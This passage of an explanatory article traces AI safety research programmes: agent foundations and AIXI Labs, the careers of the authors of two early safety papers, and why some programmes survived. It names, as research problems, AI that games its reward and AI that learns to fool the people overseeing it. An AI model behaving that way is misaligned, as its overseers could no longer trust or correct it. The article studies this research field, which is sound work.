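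Agent foundations also has a new institution, AIXI Labs, which studies the dangers of superintelligence using AIXI, an imaginary agent with unlimited computing power. AIXI considers every explanation a computer program could give of what it has seen, gives more weight to simpler ones, and chooses the actions it expects to earn the most reward. No real machine could run it, but AIXI Labs hopes to turn the best ideas from this work into safeguards for agents built on language models. When it advertised for more staff in 2026, at £120,000 to £160,000 a year, it had a core team of three, including Marcus Hutter, who invented AIXI, and the founder, Cole Wyeth. Wyeth had written or co-written four of the ten results that Arb Research listed under agent foundations. The programme is still fragile because one person accounts for so much of its output.

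The term "agent foundations" has also changed meaning. *What's next for the field of Agent Foundations* deliberately uses it for something broader than "old-school MIRI-type" work. Only a handful of people still work on MIRI's original set of problems. The broader field is doing better, though part of the improvement is relabelling.

### Where ten authors went

Two early papers make it possible to follow people and ideas separately. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) described five practical problems:

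- harmful side effects
- AI that games its reward
- oversight when human attention is scarce
- safe exploration
- situations unlike those in training

*Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* came out a year later. Amodei and Christiano worked on both papers, which have ten authors between them.

| Author | Paper | Where they worked then | Where they went |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | Both | Google Brain, then OpenAI | Anthropic |
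| Paul Christiano | Both | UC Berkeley, then OpenAI | ARC, the US government, then the OpenAI nonprofit's board |
| Chris Olah | 2016 | Google Brain | OpenAI, then Anthropic |
| John Schulman | 2016 | OpenAI | Anthropic, then Thinking Machines Lab |
| Jacob Steinhardt | 2016 | Stanford | UC Berkeley and Transluce |
| Dan Mané | 2016 | Google Brain | SourceCred, a project to reward open-source contributors |
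| Jan Leike | 2017 | DeepMind | OpenAI, then Anthropic |
| Tom Brown | 2017 | OpenAI and Google Brain | OpenAI, then Anthropic |
| Shane Legg | 2017 | DeepMind | Stayed at DeepMind |
| Miljan Martic | 2017 | DeepMind | Still there in 2018; later moves unclear |

Five of the ten researchers have worked at Anthropic, and four are still there. Six worked for OpenAI around the time of these papers or later, and all six left its staff, though Christiano returned as a director. If research programmes depended on their leaders, these departures should have ended this one at OpenAI.

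Every company that lost authors continued the work. OpenAI still trains its models on feedback, and Google DeepMind still researches oversight and AI that games its reward, long after Leike left. The problems also outlasted the original teams. Open Philanthropy's *TAIS RFP Research Areas* (2025), a guide for grant applicants, lists AI that learns to fool the people overseeing it, which combines two of the five problems from 2016.

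Some of the 2016 co-authors also stayed connected. Steinhardt's nonprofit, Transluce, builds AI tools for explaining other AIs, and Schulman is one of its donors, according to Arb Research.

The ten people in this table are unusually successful, so their careers aren't typical. Less well-known engineers may have had to drop a line of research after a split, and they wouldn't appear in a table like this.

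### Why these programmes survived

These programmes may have survived because they produced results on models that already existed. This explanation fits human feedback very well and capability tests fairly well. Researchers could see within weeks whether an idea worked, and show it to colleagues who didn't care about AI risk. Interpretability fits less well, since it grew for years before it had much practical use, and the disappointing results of 2025 haven't shrunk it much. Agent foundations produced no results on existing models, and it lost its main institution.

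Funders may also have favoured work that is easy to judge. The organizers of AFFINE argue that researchers settle too early for problems they can publish on within months, because they need status and grants. The organizers have an interest in saying so, since they are raising money for the alternative, but Open Philanthropy's guide gives their argument some support. It lists many kinds of experiments on existing models, along with a few openings for theory and "moonshots". Governments have been more open to theory than AFFINE's complaint suggests. UK AISI includes learning theory in its Alignment Project, a research grant programme. The survey also lists UK AISI among the funders of Vanessa Kosoy's mathematical programme, which has about three full-time people.

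Usefulness to companies with a lot of computing power best explains a programme's size. Human feedback makes a chatbot pleasant to use, so companies put hundreds of people on it. Tests help them satisfy regulators and worried customers. Oversight of superhuman AI has no customers yet and far fewer staff. Companies' interest doesn't explain everything, though. Interpretability got one of the larger teams, even though Arb Research estimates that safety staff make up less than 5% of the workforce at each of five large developers. Nor does companies' interest explain why agent foundations continued. That probably has more to do with cost, since a mathematician needs a salary but no giant computer.

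Research mostly continued where its leaders took colleagues and money. Olah made Anthropic a centre of interpretability, and Barnes made METR a centre of testing. But work on human feedback continued at OpenAI after its inventors left, and OpenCog did not thrive despite Ben Goertzel's long devotion to it, which shows that a loyal leader isn't enough.

Publication also seems to help a programme survive. The clearest failure is MIRI's secret programme of 2017, which outsiders couldn't continue because they didn't know what it was. Agent foundations was also a MIRI programme with the same pessimistic leaders, but its main results were public, so people who had never worked at MIRI could build on them.

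Five programmes are too few to separate these causes properly. Work that gets results on current models is usually useful to companies, and its leaders find it easier to raise money. Usefulness to companies looks like the strongest cause, mainly because it also accounts for the huge differences in size.

### What would probably have survived anyway

Methods that several laboratories developed independently would probably have survived without the splits. Training on human feedback nearly meets that description. OpenAI and DeepMind jointly published "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" in 2017, more than three years before Anthropic's founders left OpenAI, so two large companies would have had the method anyway. Other researchers had also been training AI on people's preferences for years. But the similar assistants that three companies published in 2022 are not independent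 evidence that the method would have survived, because people who wrote the 2017 paper had worked at all three.

Sparse autoencoders are a better test. Conjecture researchers posted early results with them in December 2022. Another group outside the big companies published a paper applying them to language models in September 2023, and Anthropic published its own about three weeks later. Neuroscientists had used the underlying mathematics since the 1990s. But all three groups had learned from a 2022 paper by Olah's team, so they weren't fully independent. Olah could presumably have written that paper at OpenAI, perhaps with a smaller team.

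Capability tests would almost certainly exist even if Barnes had stayed at OpenAI, since Google DeepMind, OpenAI and the British government all built their own. But they might be less independent, because one of the people best able to criticize OpenAI's tests would have been working for the company.

Oversight research may have lost the most. Without the fight over Sam Altman, the Superalignment team might have had its full four years, but it might have stayed small because OpenAI was reportedly refusing it computing power.

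Without a split, agent foundations would probably have been neglected. MIRI had stopped trying to expand its agent foundations team years before 2024, and Hutter had worked out AIXI in 2000 without the institute's help. AI may now be helping the theorists. Demski says that with Claude 4.8 he can "just keep going and keep making progress" on his research. AFFINE's organizers expect AI to be much better at solving well-defined problems than at finding the right ones. If so, a few theorists who know what to ask could get a lot more done, though they would still have to check the answers to previously unsolved questions.
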